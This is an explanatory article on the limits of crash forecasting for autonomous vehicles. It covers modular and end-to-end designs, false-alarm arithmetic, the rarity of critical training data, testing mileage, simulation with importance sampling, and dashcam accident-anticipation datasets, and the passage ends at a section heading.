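# Limits of prediction for autonomous vehicles: why crash forecasts miss unexpected events

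## How a self-driving car forecasts the road ahead

A self-driving car has an automated driving system, the hardware and software that drive it without a human at the controls. Such cars already carry paying passengers. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that Waymo runs driverless rides in 15 US metropolitan areas. Like a human driver, the system has to act on guesses about the near future. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 14 metres every second and cannot stop instantly, so its software must consider where other road users will be as well as where they are.

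For example, a cyclist might be riding at 18 kilometres an hour towards a parked van ten metres away, with a driverless car 25 metres behind the bicycle travelling at 50 kilometres an hour. In two seconds the cyclist reaches the van and must either stop or swing out into the car's lane. If the bicycle and the car both keep their speed, the car catches up less than a second later, while the cyclist is still beside the van.

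### Five stages, and how an error travels

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical design as a chain of separate modules: sensing, mapping, perception, prediction, planning and control. Five stages are enough for sorting failures: sensing, recognition, forecasting, decision and fallback. Recognition includes mapping, decision combines planning and control, and fallback is added to the classical chain.

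Sensing turns the street into measurements. Cameras pick up colours and signs, lidar (ranging by laser) measures three-dimensional shape, and radar tracks speed, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Each sensor has its own weaknesses in bad weather. This stage produces images and clouds of points, in which the car has not yet identified objects such as cyclists.

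Recognition turns the measurements into a list of objects, losing much of the detail. The list might hold a stationary van and a cyclist ten metres behind it, moving towards it at five metres a second. According to *Li-ViP3D++* (2026), a paper on combining recognition and forecasting in one model, the modules in conventional designs often pass on only selected descriptors, such as position, velocity and acceleration. The list may therefore have no field for the cyclist's glance over the shoulder, which a human driver would read as a sign of a coming swerve.

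Forecasting uses the list to produce possible paths for each road user, usually with a probability for each path. Here it might give a 60 per cent chance that the bicycle swings left and a 40 per cent chance that it stops behind the van. The decision stage then selects a path for the car and converts it into steering, throttle and braking. With those odds the car should slow down and stay behind the bicycle. Liu and Feng (2022) point out in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* that a system drives too timidly if it overestimates dangerous behaviour and runs into failures it had not allowed for if it underestimates it.

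Fallback is what the vehicle does when it cannot continue normally, such as stopping or asking a remote worker for help. It suits problems that leave time to respond. If the van has blocked the whole street, a remote worker has time to look at the pictures and suggest a way round, but nobody can do that in the three seconds between a swerve and a collision.

An error at one stage becomes input to the next. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, by Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues at Bosch (2024), gives an example. A neural network has a hidden weakness, for instance because its training images did not include a particular sign that requires cars to stop. When the car meets that sign, the network gives a wrong output, and the car may fail to stop. The car may still stop if the network mistakes the sign for a different one that also requires stopping. Because a wrong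 output does not always lead to a dangerous manoeuvre, counts of recognition errors are a poor substitute for counts of near misses.

The forecast can fail if the cyclist is replaced by a rider on an electric scooter. Abrecht and colleagues use the scooter as their example of a road user whom many training sets lack and whom a detector would generally label a pedestrian. If the forecasting model relies heavily on that label and predicts walking pace, its forecast for two seconds ahead puts the rider about seven metres short of the van, when in fact the rider will already be steering round it. The car therefore keeps its speed. The same labelling mistake would do no harm if the forecasting model gave more weight to the rider's measured velocity.

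A subtler fault is flicker, in which a detector reports an object in one video frame and misses it in the next, although the scene has hardly changed. The software that joins detections into a track must then estimate the object's speed and direction from a series with gaps.

An investigator can class a failure by the earliest stage whose output was wrong:

| Stage | A failure that begins there, in the cyclist's case |
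|---|---|
| Sensing | Glare or dirt hides the cyclist, and the measurements contain no trace of a rider |
| Recognition | The measurements contain the cyclist, but the object list omits the rider or carries a wrong label |
| Forecasting | The list is right, but the swing to the left is missing from the predicted paths or has far too low a probability |
| Decision | The forecast gives the swing a fair probability, and the car keeps its speed |
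| Fallback | The car cannot get past and stops in a dangerous place, or help arrives too late |

Distinguishing forecasting from decision-making matters most when someone calls a crash unforeseeable. If the car had already listed the hazard and made a reasonable forecast for it, a better forecast would not have prevented the crash.

### One model instead of five

Many newer systems combine the stages. In an end-to-end design, a single neural network takes in sensor data and outputs steering and acceleration. Developers train the network as a whole, using errors in its driving to adjust every layer. Tesla moved its driver-supervised system, Full Self-Driving, to this design with version 12 in 2024, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) lists Wayve and Waabi as companies taking the same approach.

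One reason for building end-to-end systems is that errors in a modular system can pass from one module to the next. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) gives the example of a misclassified traffic light that leads to a wrong path and possibly a collision. Another reason is that teams build and evaluate the modules separately. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, notes that a recognition module can score well on measures that have little to do with planning, while a forecasting module can produce predictions that are of no use to the planner. The same survey argues that the term "end-to-end" is used too broadly, since many systems described that way keep much of their internal structure.

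In Waymo's current design, described in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), one component both predicts the behaviour of other road users and generates the car's own path. *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, from the commentary site Understanding AI, describes this as end-to-end training, just like Tesla's. But the model also outputs explicit objects and road features, and separate software checks each proposed path before the car follows it. Waymo argues that nobody can properly explain the failures of a pure end-to-end network. The company says it tried such systems and found that they did not meet its safety requirements. This is some evidence against them, though Axios notes that the standards Waymo recommends would favour the firm with the longest head start.

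An engineer investigating a crash can check whether the cyclist was on the software's object list, if it keeps one. If it doesn't, there may be nothing to check. The five stages then describe jobs the network has to do somehow rather than parts that someone can inspect, so the engineer has to infer the class of failure.

### Three things called predicting an accident

Motion forecasting, the third stage above, predicts the paths of other road users as a set of positions over the next several seconds. It does not predict accidents, because an ordinary movement such as the cyclist's swing to the left is dangerous only in combination with what the car does.

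In accident anticipation, by contrast, a model processes live video, often from a dashboard camera, and at each moment gives the whole scene a single score, such as 0.8, for the chance of an imminent crash. The model need not identify who will hit whom. When the score passes a threshold, the system raises an alarm. The time between the alarm and the crash, called the time-to-accident, is also a matter of seconds.

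Statistical estimates of crash risk give a rate or a total for a road or a fleet over months or years. Waymo (2026), for instance, estimates from 270 million driverless miles up to the end of June 2026 that at least 841 people avoided injuries they would otherwise have suffered. A fleet-wide total like this can't be used to predict whether a particular cyclist will swerve.

People easily confuse one meaning of "prediction" with another. A fleet that seldom encounters flooded roads can have a low crash rate and still forecast badly on them. A model may raise alarms three seconds before most crashes in a video collection, but this doesn't show that it can steer a car to avoid them.

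### Counting hits and false alarms

Accident anticipation and hazard detection share a small set of measures. Suppose a model scores 1,000 short video clips, of which 100 end in a crash:

| | Crash follows | No crash | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| No alarm | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The detection rate, called recall in papers, is the share of real crashes that the model flags (80 of 100, or 80 per cent). The false-alarm rate is the share of safe clips that it flags (90 of 900, or 10 per cent). Precision is the share of alarms that are followed by a crash (80 of 170, or 47 per cent).

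Some researchers instead report false alarms per minute of safe driving, which can make the same error rate look much worse. If each clip lasts five seconds, the 900 safe clips amount to 75 minutes, so 90 false alarms, or 10 per cent of the clips, come to 1.2 a minute. A car that braked at each one would brake needlessly more than once a minute, which would be intolerable.

Lowering the alarm threshold catches more crashes but also produces more false alarms. Liu and Feng want a self-driving car to have high precision and even higher recall, because a single missed hazard can kill, while too many false alarms make the car overcautious. Precision also depends on the base rate, meaning how often crashes occur, and in ordinary driving they occur in far fewer than one clip in ten.

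### What the training data leave out

All these models learn from examples. Nebot and Berrio Perez explain that developers of end-to-end systems typically start with imitation, training the network to reproduce what human drivers did in a large collection of recordings. The network then drives competently in ordinary situations but is weak in those the recordings rarely cover. A second round of training therefore concentrates on unusual cases, some from the fleet and some from simulation, and rewards the network for safe outcomes rather than for resembling a human driver.

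Public roads are an open world, where objects and events turn up that no list or training set contains. A conventional object classifier works as if the world were closed, meaning that everything that can occur is on a list. It divides its confidence among a fixed set of classes, so if it has no class for scooter riders, it has to score a scooter rider as a pedestrian, a cyclist or something else on the list. A score of 95 per cent for "pedestrian" therefore does not mean a 95 per cent chance of being right.

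Engineers call sensor data unlike the training data an out-of-distribution input. The cause may be a new kind of vehicle, an ageing camera or winter conditions. According to Abrecht and colleagues, a network can be right about something it has never encountered, but errors become more likely as it receives more unfamiliar data. They also argue that some gap between the training data and the road will always remain. Nebot and Berrio Perez are more hopeful. They argue that models trained on vast fleet recordings cope better with unusual situations because fewer of them are new to the model. Both views can be true, since more data narrows the gap but the situations it still misses are the most unusual ones.

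Epistemic uncertainty is the part of a forecast's uncertainty that more data would reduce. If the training set held few cargo bicycles, the model's forecast for a cargo bicycle is unreliable, and several thousand more recordings would improve it. Aleatoric uncertainty remains however many recordings the developers add. The cyclist behind the van, for example, may not have decided yet whether to stop or swing out. A larger data set can establish that 60 per cent of cyclists in that position swing out, but not what this one will do. The boundary between the two types depends partly on the model's inputs. A model that also receives data on the cyclist's glance over the shoulder might predict the move with far less uncertainty than one that receives only position and speed.

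A car could use the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty to drive more carefully, or to hand over to its fallback, when its model faces unfamiliar conditions, but the two are hard to measure. A single network can learn to estimate aleatoric uncertainty. Estimating epistemic uncertainty takes an extra step, such as running the network several times with random parts switched off and checking how much the outputs differ. These estimates also come from neural networks, so they have the same failings and are least reliable in the conditions where the car needs them. Abrecht and colleagues warn that a network's stated confidence, which often matches its real accuracy poorly to begin with, gets worse on out-of-distribution inputs.

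### Where the car may drive

No company offers a car that can drive itself everywhere. Each system has an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it has approval to drive. The standard definition, from the engineering body SAE, is the conditions the system was designed for, including limits on place and time of day.

The manufacturer proposes the domain. A draft United Nations regulation left the description of the domain to the manufacturer, according to the law firm Sidley's note *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The UN rules for driverless systems that followed on 24 June 2026 rest on a safety case, the manufacturer's structured argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

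In California, manufacturers may not deploy driverless cars until the Department of Motor Vehicles approves their application, under California DMV's *Adopted Regulatory Text Article 3.8*. Except for heavy trucks, the applicant must first certify at least 50,000 autonomous test miles throughout the intended domain, according to California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.8 Regulations*. The department can also remove part of a domain, because the state's new rules allow it to impose targeted restrictions, as Land Line's *California DMVs adopt new AV rules* reports. On 11 November 2026, it barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state after they had repeatedly entered construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

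A domain is described in words, and Abrecht and colleagues stress that no such description can capture every detail of a scene. "City streets by day, in dry weather" would cover the cyclist and the van, but also a cyclist with a ladder across the handlebars, for whom the training data may offer no precedent. A car can therefore be driving where its permit allows and still encounter something its models have no sound basis for forecasting.

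## Theory: why rare events are hard to learn from and to test for

Collecting more recordings fills gaps in the training data for common situations, but does so slowly, if at all, for rare ones. The reason is elementary probability, which also limits crash alarms and road tests.

### How a network learns from an average

A neural network contains millions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, software runs the network on an example, measures the error and calculates how a small change in each weight would alter that error. The results, together called the gradient, show how to adjust each weight to reduce the error. A single example may be unusual, so the software averages the gradients over a batch of examples before changing the weights.

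Liu and Feng start from this average. They divide driving data into a small critical part, such as crashes and near misses, and a large ordinary part from which the network learns almost nothing about safety. The ordinary part tends to bury the information in the critical part, a problem they call the "curse of rarity."

Suppose that one recording in a million is critical, as in Liu and Feng's example, and consider a single weight. Each critical recording pushes the weight up by 1, and each ordinary recording pushes it up or down by 1 at random. The ordinary pushes cancel out in the long run, so the correct average push is one millionth upwards. In a batch of a million recordings, however, the ordinary pushes leave a random remainder of about one thousandth in the average. That is 1,000 times as large as the correct push, and it points down as often as up. Shrinking the remainder to the size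 of the correct push would take a batch of about a trillion recordings.

If the software sets every ordinary push to zero and still divides by a million, the expected push is still one millionth. The only remaining noise comes from the number of critical recordings in the batch, which may by chance be none, one or two. This noise is also about one millionth, so filtering has made the noise 1,000 times smaller. Statisticians usually work with the square of the noise, called the variance, which has fallen by a factor of a million.

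Liu and Feng's theorem generalises the example. Let X be the push from a randomly drawn recording, μ its correct average and ρ the critical share. If the ordinary pushes average to zero, the filtered average has the same expected value as the full average, and its variance is never larger. Under one further assumption,

variance of the filtered average ≤ ρ × variance of the full average.

The proof also requires X² to be independent of whether the recording is critical. For a single recording, the filtered variance is the mean of X² with ordinary recordings counted as zero, minus μ². Independence makes the first term equal to ρ times the mean of X² over all recordings. Since ρ is below 1, μ² is at least ρμ², so the filtered variance is at most ρ × (mean of X² − μ²), which is ρ times the full variance.

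Liu and Feng published a revised version in *Nature Communications* in 2024, in which the variance grows exponentially with rarity. This is equivalent to the original result because they measure rarity on a logarithmic scale, where one in a million is 6 and one in ten million is 7. Halving the critical share still doubles the factor.

Even with filtering, developers in the example must gather a million recordings to get one critical one. They need even more as the car improves, because a safer car has fewer near misses to learn from. Liu and Feng mention one way to find critical recordings, Tesla's "shadow mode", which compares the human driver's actions with those the software would have chosen, but they note that the literature gives no details of it.

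### How far the millionfold factor holds

The independence assumption requires ordinary recordings to change the weights as much, on average, as critical ones do. Liu and Feng defend it mainly for the start of training, when the weights are random and the network's errors are about equally large on all recordings. They add that the assumption simplifies the analysis and that the problem can persist without it.

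Later in training, the assumption is much less plausible. A network that has learned to follow a lane makes small errors on ordinary recordings and large ones on the crashes it has hardly seen, so the ordinary pushes shrink. In the one-weight example, this quickly reduces the benefit of filtering. If ordinary pushes are a tenth as large as critical ones, filtering cuts the variance by a factor of 10,000 instead of a million. If they are a thousandth as large, it only halves the variance. The noise problem eases as the network gets better at ordinary driving, but critical recordings remain just as scarce.

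The theorem also assumes that ordinary recordings contribute nothing on average, which is false for a network learning to drive from scratch. Such a network learns from ordinary recordings to stay in its lane and stop at red lights, and it would not learn these skills if a developer filtered those recordings out. The assumption fits Liu and Feng's own application better, because their network learns to control simulated vehicles that try to make a self-driving car crash, and it can learn little from uneventful traffic.

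Someone must also decide which moments are critical, since even a crash recording may begin with several harmless seconds before another driver does something dangerous. According to Liu and Feng, crashes alone may not be enough, because the network also needs near misses to compare what failed with what succeeded.

An experiment that Liu helped run gives the theorem some support. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained a network to steer the eight vehicles nearest to a simulated self-driving car, and rewarded the network with 20 points for every crash it caused. The network made no progress when it learned from all the data. When the team removed the non-critical moments, which were 99.3 per cent of all time steps, and changed nothing else, the network learned to cause more crashes.

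Feng and colleagues infer from the theorem and the share of data removed that the filter cut the variance by about 99.3 per cent, or a factor of about 140. They did not measure this reduction. The experiment shows that filtering can make a training run succeed when it would otherwise fail, but it doesn't test the millionfold figure.

A simpler remedy is to show the network its rare examples more often. Liu and Feng argue in their 2024 version that existing methods of this kind can handle up to about 1,000 common examples for each rare one, but the ratio in safety-critical driving tasks often exceeds a million to one. A network shown the same 20 crashes thousands of times may also memorise them and fail to recognise any others.

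### Why most alarms from a good model are false

Rarity causes a separate problem once the model is running. Suppose an accident-anticipation model flags 90 per cent of the clips that end in a crash and 1 per cent of the safe ones. A researcher tests it on 3,000 clips, a third of which end in a crash, as they might in a dashcam collection. The model raises 900 correct alarms and 20 false ones, so about 98 per cent of its alarms are correct.

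On the road, perhaps one clip in a million ends in a crash. Over a million such clips, the model will raise an average of 0.9 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. That is roughly 11,000 false alarms for each correct one, even though the model's detection rate and false-alarm rate haven't changed.

Under Bayes' rule, an alarm multiplies the odds of a crash by the ratio of the detection rate to the false-alarm rate, which is 90 here. Prior odds of one to two become 45 to one, while prior odds of one to a million become about one to 11,000. For half the alarms to be right at the lower odds, the model would have to catch 90 per cent of crashes while flagging no more than about one safe clip in a million.

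The true rate may be even lower than one in a million. Feng and colleagues put the crash rate of average American drivers at about 1.9 per million miles. At 30 miles an hour, a five-second clip covers a twenty-fourth of a mile, so only about one clip in 13 million would end in a crash. The model would then raise about 140,000 false alarms for each correct alarm, and would raise one about every eight minutes of driving.

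The same arithmetic applies to more capable models. In *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems*, Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024) built a predictor for extremely imbalanced data and tested it on two simple simulated tasks, landing a spacecraft and walking on two legs. In the landing task, it identified 99.18 per cent of dangerous moments and 99.06 per cent of safe ones. The training data held about 12,600 safe moments for each dangerous one, and at that ratio those rates imply about 119 false alarms for each correct alarm. The walking task was harder, and its results imply about 1,400 false alarms for each correct one.

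Bai and colleagues filter the data in stages, with each stage handling the cases the previous one could not separate. In the landing task, the share of safe moments still flagged fell to about 5 per cent after the initial filter, 1.6 per cent after a second model and 0.94 per cent after a final round of training. The initial filter cut false alarms twentyfold, but the final round cut them by less than half, probably because the remaining moments looked most like danger. Likewise, a second alarm on the same car would multiply the odds by another 90 only if its errors were independent of the first alarm's, which is unlikely if both models use the same camera.

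False alarms are tolerable if the response is mild enough. A car can ease off the accelerator on a weak warning, but it needs much better evidence to brake hard. The base rate is also higher beside a playing child than on an empty road, so a model that combines the alarm with such context can start from a probability higher than one in a million.

### How many miles without a death

Rarity also determines how long a road test must last. Suppose that human driving leads to one death per 100 million miles, the round figure Liu and Feng use, and that deaths occur independently at a constant rate. A car exactly as safe as a human driver would then complete m miles without a death with probability e^(−m / 100 million). To limit such a car's chance of passing by luck to 5 per cent, a convincing test must last at least 100 million × ln 20, or about 300 million miles.

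Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, popularized calculations of this kind in 2016. They concluded that clearly demonstrating safety would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving and, in some scenarios, hundreds of billions (quoted in O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018, *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*).

Even 300 million miles may be too few, because a car that is safer than a human driver could still have a fatal crash in that distance. A car twice as safe would have only a 22 per cent chance of covering the distance without a death, and a car ten times as safe would have a 74 per cent chance. If one death occurs, the car needs about 474 million miles in total to support the same claim.

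Estimating the death rate takes far longer than showing that it is below some limit. To estimate it to within 20 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, a tester must observe about 96 deaths, because the relative error shrinks with the square root of the count. At one death per 100 million miles, that takes 9.6 billion miles of driving. Kalra and Paddock used a slightly higher death rate and arrived at 8.8 billion miles. They calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 400 years to cover that distance.

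In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a system-safety mailing list, one contributor questioned the assumption of a fleet of only 100 cars. A fleet of 100,000, with each car driving an hour a day on 250 days of the year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. It would cover 300 million miles in about six months. Waymo's 270 million driverless miles are already close to that second total, so mileage alone is no longer a decisive objection.

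It is more doubtful that all those miles count towards one claim. Koopman (2025), an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, warned in the same discussion that every software update or change in the surroundings may invalidate earlier experience. He added that the human death rate is hard to determine because it varies with many factors. A developer who releases new software every month would have to argue that each version is at least as safe as the last, and the miles alone don't establish this.

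Testers can shorten the wait by using other evidence as well. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* describes work on how much driving adds to engineers' existing confidence. For example, design reviews and track tests might leave them 90 per cent sure that a car is ten times as safe as a human driver, with a 10 per cent chance that it is only as safe. After 100 million miles without a death, they could be 96 per cent sure. Most of that confidence would come from the earlier evidence, so it needs as much scrutiny as the mileage.

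Testers can also count events less severe than deaths. If average drivers have 1.9 crashes per million miles, about 1.6 million miles without a crash would support the claim that an autonomous vehicle crashes no more often than they do. That result is weak evidence about deaths unless crash and death rates decrease together.

### Surprises that hardly ever repeat

The mileage calculation treats all deaths as one kind of event, while Koopman's heavy-tail argument concerns the number of different causes. If a few causes account for most of the danger, engineers will encounter them in testing and can fix them. But when the danger is spread across thousands of causes, each contributing a tiny part, most will not have appeared by the end of the test.

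In slides for a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) compared two imaginary worlds. In both, a car encounters an unsafe surprise once every million miles before any fixes, and testing lasts a billion miles:

| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Miles between two surprises of one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Surprises during the test | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
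| Kinds that turn up during the test | All 100, about ten times each | About 1,000, or 1 per cent |
| Miles between surprises after engineers fix every kind they met | With luck, no surprises remain | 1.01 million |

If each of 100,000 kinds of surprise occurred once per 100 million miles, a car would meet a surprise every 1,000 miles on average. In a million test miles it would meet about 1,000 surprises, nearly all of different kinds. Fixing every one would remove about 1 per cent of the danger, and the car would still meet a surprise about every 1,010 miles.

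Both worlds produce about 1,000 surprises in a billion miles, so a developer can't tell them apart by the total alone, but can by counting how often each kind occurs. In the world with 100 kinds, the test soon stops producing new ones. In the other, about 990 kinds will have occurred exactly once, which suggests that roughly 99 per cent of future surprises will also be new. A company that keeps a good list of its surprises can therefore test the argument. Koopman put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" in the slides.

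The list of possible surprises is probably very long. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman points out that a surprise can involve only familiar objects. If a pedestrian is resting a hand on a fixed stop sign, the car should stop and then go on when the way is clear, but if a road worker is holding a similar sign on a loose pole, the car must wait until the worker turns it to "slow". People, poles and stop signs are all common in training data, but what the car should do depends on how they are arranged. One hundred familiar elements can form 161,700 combinations of three, though few of these would be dangerous.

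The arithmetic is weakest in assuming that each fix removes only one kind of surprise. If each fix in the 100,000-kind world also handled 100 kinds at random, a billion miles of testing would remove nearly two thirds of the danger instead of 1 per cent. Liu and Feng make the related point that people learn to drive in less than about 100 hours, so they can't be relying on having seen everything. How far a self-driving system generalises from one fix to similar situations is an empirical question that the slides don't settle. Koopman is pessimistic, arguing that the world keeps changing and that retraining sometimes fails to fix even the fault it was meant to fix, possibly because faults in end-to-end systems are hard to trace to particular data.

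Liu and Feng's 2024 version argues that the difficulty comes from events being rare in a complicated environment, and that the shape of the distribution, including its tail, is not essential. A kind of crash that happens once in a billion miles is indeed hard to learn from, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. But the shape matters a great deal to a company deciding whether another year of driving and fixing problems will make its cars much safer.

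Koopman concluded in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that if the tail is heavy, repeatedly driving a car and fixing its failures may never make it acceptably safe. The car would also need a way to recognize a surprise, so that it can stay safe without understanding what it sees.

### Making rare events happen more often

Simulation avoids the long wait for dangerous events to happen on the road, because engineers can make them as frequent as they want. To keep this from inflating the estimated crash rate, engineers use importance sampling, which adjusts the weight of each result to account for how rare the event is in real driving.

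Suppose another driver cuts in sharply in one run out of 10,000 under normal conditions. The simulator raises this to one run in ten, 1,000 times the normal rate, so each crash that follows a cut-in counts as a thousandth of a crash. If 200 of 10,000 runs end in such a crash, the corrected total is 0.2 crashes, or one per 50,000 runs. Ordinary sampling would have produced about one cut-in in the same number of runs, and probably no crash.

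The saving can be large because ordinary sampling needs so many runs. O'Kelly and colleagues show that estimating a probability p to within a relative error ε takes about 1/(p × ε²) runs. Estimating a probability of one in 100,000 to within 10 per cent therefore takes about ten million runs.

They built a simulator to reduce this number. It modelled the car under test and five other vehicles on about two kilometres of a Californian motorway. The other five drove according to a model trained on videos of real traffic. The software ran a batch of simulations, picked out the most dangerous ones, shifted the starting positions, speeds and driving styles towards them, and repeated the process. It came to favour scenarios in which other vehicles boxed in the test car and those behind drove about 20 per cent faster.

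This produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as ordinary sampling in the same simulator. Because the simulations also ran faster than real time, O'Kelly and colleagues claim that each processor made testing 10 to 300 times as fast as road testing.

The new method's estimates may be too low. When the test car steered by camera images, the method gave a lower probability of danger than ordinary sampling at all four thresholds the team tried. In one case it estimated 19 dangerous events per 100,000 runs, while ordinary sampling estimated 43, a gap of about two and a half standard errors. This may be due to chance, as the samples were small. But importance sampling can also underestimate danger when it concentrates on some ways of crashing and rarely samples others.

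Feng and colleagues claim much larger gains. In their system, most of the surrounding vehicles drive normally, while a network determines when one of them makes a dangerous move and which move it makes. The network trains only on critical moments, using the same filter that made the experiment described earlier succeed.

In simulations of a 400-metre stretch of two-lane highway, measuring the crash rate to within 30 per cent took 190 million tests in ordinary traffic and about 91,000 in the new system. Crashes were about 20,000 times as frequent in the new system, but the number of tests fell only about 2,100-fold, because each provoked crash carries a small and variable weight. As a check, the team also ran 234 million tests in ordinary simulated traffic. The two sets of results matched on crash types, impact speeds and near misses, within the precision of the experiment.

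The researchers then put a real car on two test tracks in Michigan and surrounded it with virtual traffic. The measurement reached the required precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, compared with more than 20 million by the ordinary method. These results are less certain than those from the simulations, where the team could repeat the measurement many times.

| Test | Compared with | Claimed speed-up |
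|---|---|---|
| O'Kelly and colleagues: simulated motorway | Ordinary sampling in the same simulator | 2 to 20 times |
| The same motorway | Road testing | 10 to 300 times per processor |
| Feng and colleagues: 400 metres of two-lane highway | Ordinary simulated traffic | About 2,100 times |
| Feng and colleagues: 25 kilometres of three-lane highway | Ordinary simulated traffic | About 940 times |
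| Feng and colleagues: German roundabout | Ordinary simulated traffic | About 2,370 times |
| Feng and colleagues: real car on two tracks | Ordinary method with virtual traffic | About 160,000 and 180,000 times |

### Events outside the simulator's model

A thousandfold speed-up would solve Koopman's problem only if the simulator contained all 100,000 of his kinds of surprise. A billion test miles would then be as useful as a trillion ordinary ones, and each kind would turn up about ten times. If the simulator's traffic model covers only 1,000 kinds, the speed-up helps engineers find those but none of the other 99,000.

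Importance sampling can't account for events that the traffic model treats as impossible. It weights each simulated run by the run's probability in the traffic model divided by the probability with which the simulator chose it. If the model gives flooded roads a probability of zero, every run with a flood has a weight of zero. The estimated crash rate would not rise even if an engineer added many floods by hand and the car crashed in all of them.

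A simulation can easily give zero probability to events that happen on real roads. In O'Kelly and colleagues' simulation, every surrounding vehicle started within 25 centimetres of the centre of its lane, pointed within 3.6 degrees of straight ahead and travelled at 10 to 20 metres a second, so no run could begin with a broken-down van across the road. In Feng and colleagues' crash-seeking experiment, the other vehicles could change lane or choose an acceleration, but they could not brake harder than 4 metres per second squared, about half of what a car can reach in an emergency stop on a dry road.

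Feng and colleagues use "unbiased" to mean that their estimates match, on average, those from ordinary simulated traffic. The estimates may still differ from results on real roads. The researchers add that their study mainly covers moving vehicles and the shape of the road, and that including weather would take more data. The University of Michigan (2023) describes the research as learning from real traffic data that contain rare safety-critical events, so the model depends on somebody having recorded such events.

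Probabilities that are merely too low cause a milder version of the same fault. If drivers run a certain red light ten times as often as the model assumes, the estimate includes only a tenth of the resulting crashes. Liu and Feng give one in a million as a typical probability for a safety-critical manoeuvre by another road user. An error of only one in 100,000 would be ten times that value.

Some newer tools simulate richer worlds. In *The Curse of Rarity (and How Simulators Can Help)*, Stevens (2025) presents two from Mcity, the University of Michigan's test site: an open-source digital copy of the site, and TeraSim, which models how other road users behave. Developers including Waymo also use generative AI, which can produce synthetic sensor data for scenes that no test car has recorded. A generator trained on a wide range of video might render a flooded street even if the company's own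 driving data contain none.

This makes an absolute zero less likely, but a useful test needs more than a convincing picture of a flood. The simulator must also get the water's depth, the tyres' grip and other drivers' behaviour right. To turn the result into a crash rate, engineers need to know how often streets flood, which they would have to take from weather and road records. Somebody must also think to ask for a flood, unless the generator happens to produce one. Koopman expects generated training data to help with some unusual combinations of familiar things, but he bets that it won't be enough, because a generator is itself a statistical model with limits.

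Simulators can still reveal faults when their probabilities are wrong. O'Kelly and colleagues argue that their method finds dangerous scenarios efficiently even with an inaccurate traffic model. A team that sees its software drive into simulated floodwater can fix the fault, even if the simulator misjudges how likely floods are. But without accurate probabilities, the team can't tell from the simulation how much safer the fix will make the fleet.

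## Dashcam experiments: how early models foresee a crash

Researchers test accident anticipation on recorded video. They show a model the seconds before a real crash, note when it raises an alarm, and check how often it raises one in clips without a crash. Published warning times often exceed three seconds. A stricter count puts them below one second, and false alarms may still be too frequent for drivers to tolerate.

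### From video frames to an alarm

An accident-anticipation model takes in dashcam video, usually at 10 or 20 frames a second, and calculates a risk score between 0 and 1 for each frame. Many designs begin with an object detector, which picks out up to 19 vehicles and people and turns each into a list of numbers. A recurrent network combines these lists with a running summary of earlier frames, so the score can rise towards the threshold that triggers an alarm as the gap to the car ahead closes.

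Some newer models skip the object detector. *VAGNet* (Vipulananthan and Chitraranjan, 2026) feeds 16 frames at a time to a large network already trained on varied video. That network describes the picture as a whole, and a smaller network turns the description into a risk score. On a modest graphics processor, VAGNet handled 38 frames a second, while four designs that detect objects first managed between 8 and 23. Speed matters because computing time shortens the warning.

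### What the test clips contain

Most of the work relies on seven collections of video. Guan, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from the Unseen*, Zhao, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Accident Anticipation via Temporal Occurrence Prediction*, and Moura, Zhu and Zvitia (2025), in *Nexar Dashcam Collision Prediction Dataset and Challenge*, give these counts:

| Dataset | Crash clips | Safe clips | Share with a crash |
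|---|---|---|---|
| DAD | 620 | 1,130 | 35% |
| CCD | 1,500 | 3,000 | 33% |
| A3D | 1,500 | None | 100% |
| DADA-2000 | 2,000 | None | 100% |
| DoTA | 4,990 | None | 100% |
| MM-AU (CAP and DADA subsets) | 13,727 | None | 100% |
| Nexar, training set | 750, including 350 near-collisions | 750 | 50% |

Researchers can't measure false alarms with a collection that has no safe clips, so they usually extract some from the uneventful openings of the crash videos. The collections also overlap. MM-AU includes footage from CCD, A3D, DoTA and DADA-2000, so when a model trained on one collection does well on another, some of the test videos may have been in its training data.

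Most crashes in DAD do not involve the car that filmed them. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Learning Advances in Vision-Based Traffic Accident Anticipation* that about 43 per cent of DAD's crashes are between a motorcycle and a car. A model that learns to spot other people's crashes may be of limited use to the car carrying the camera, so Vipulananthan and Chitraranjan concentrate on the other datasets.

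Most papers summarise accuracy as average precision, which is precision averaged over alarm thresholds from strict to lax. A model that scores clips at random gets an average precision roughly equal to the share of crash clips. A result of 35 per cent on DAD is therefore no better than chance, and neither is 90 per cent on a test set in which nine clips in ten end in a crash.

### A dataset that models can pass without foresight

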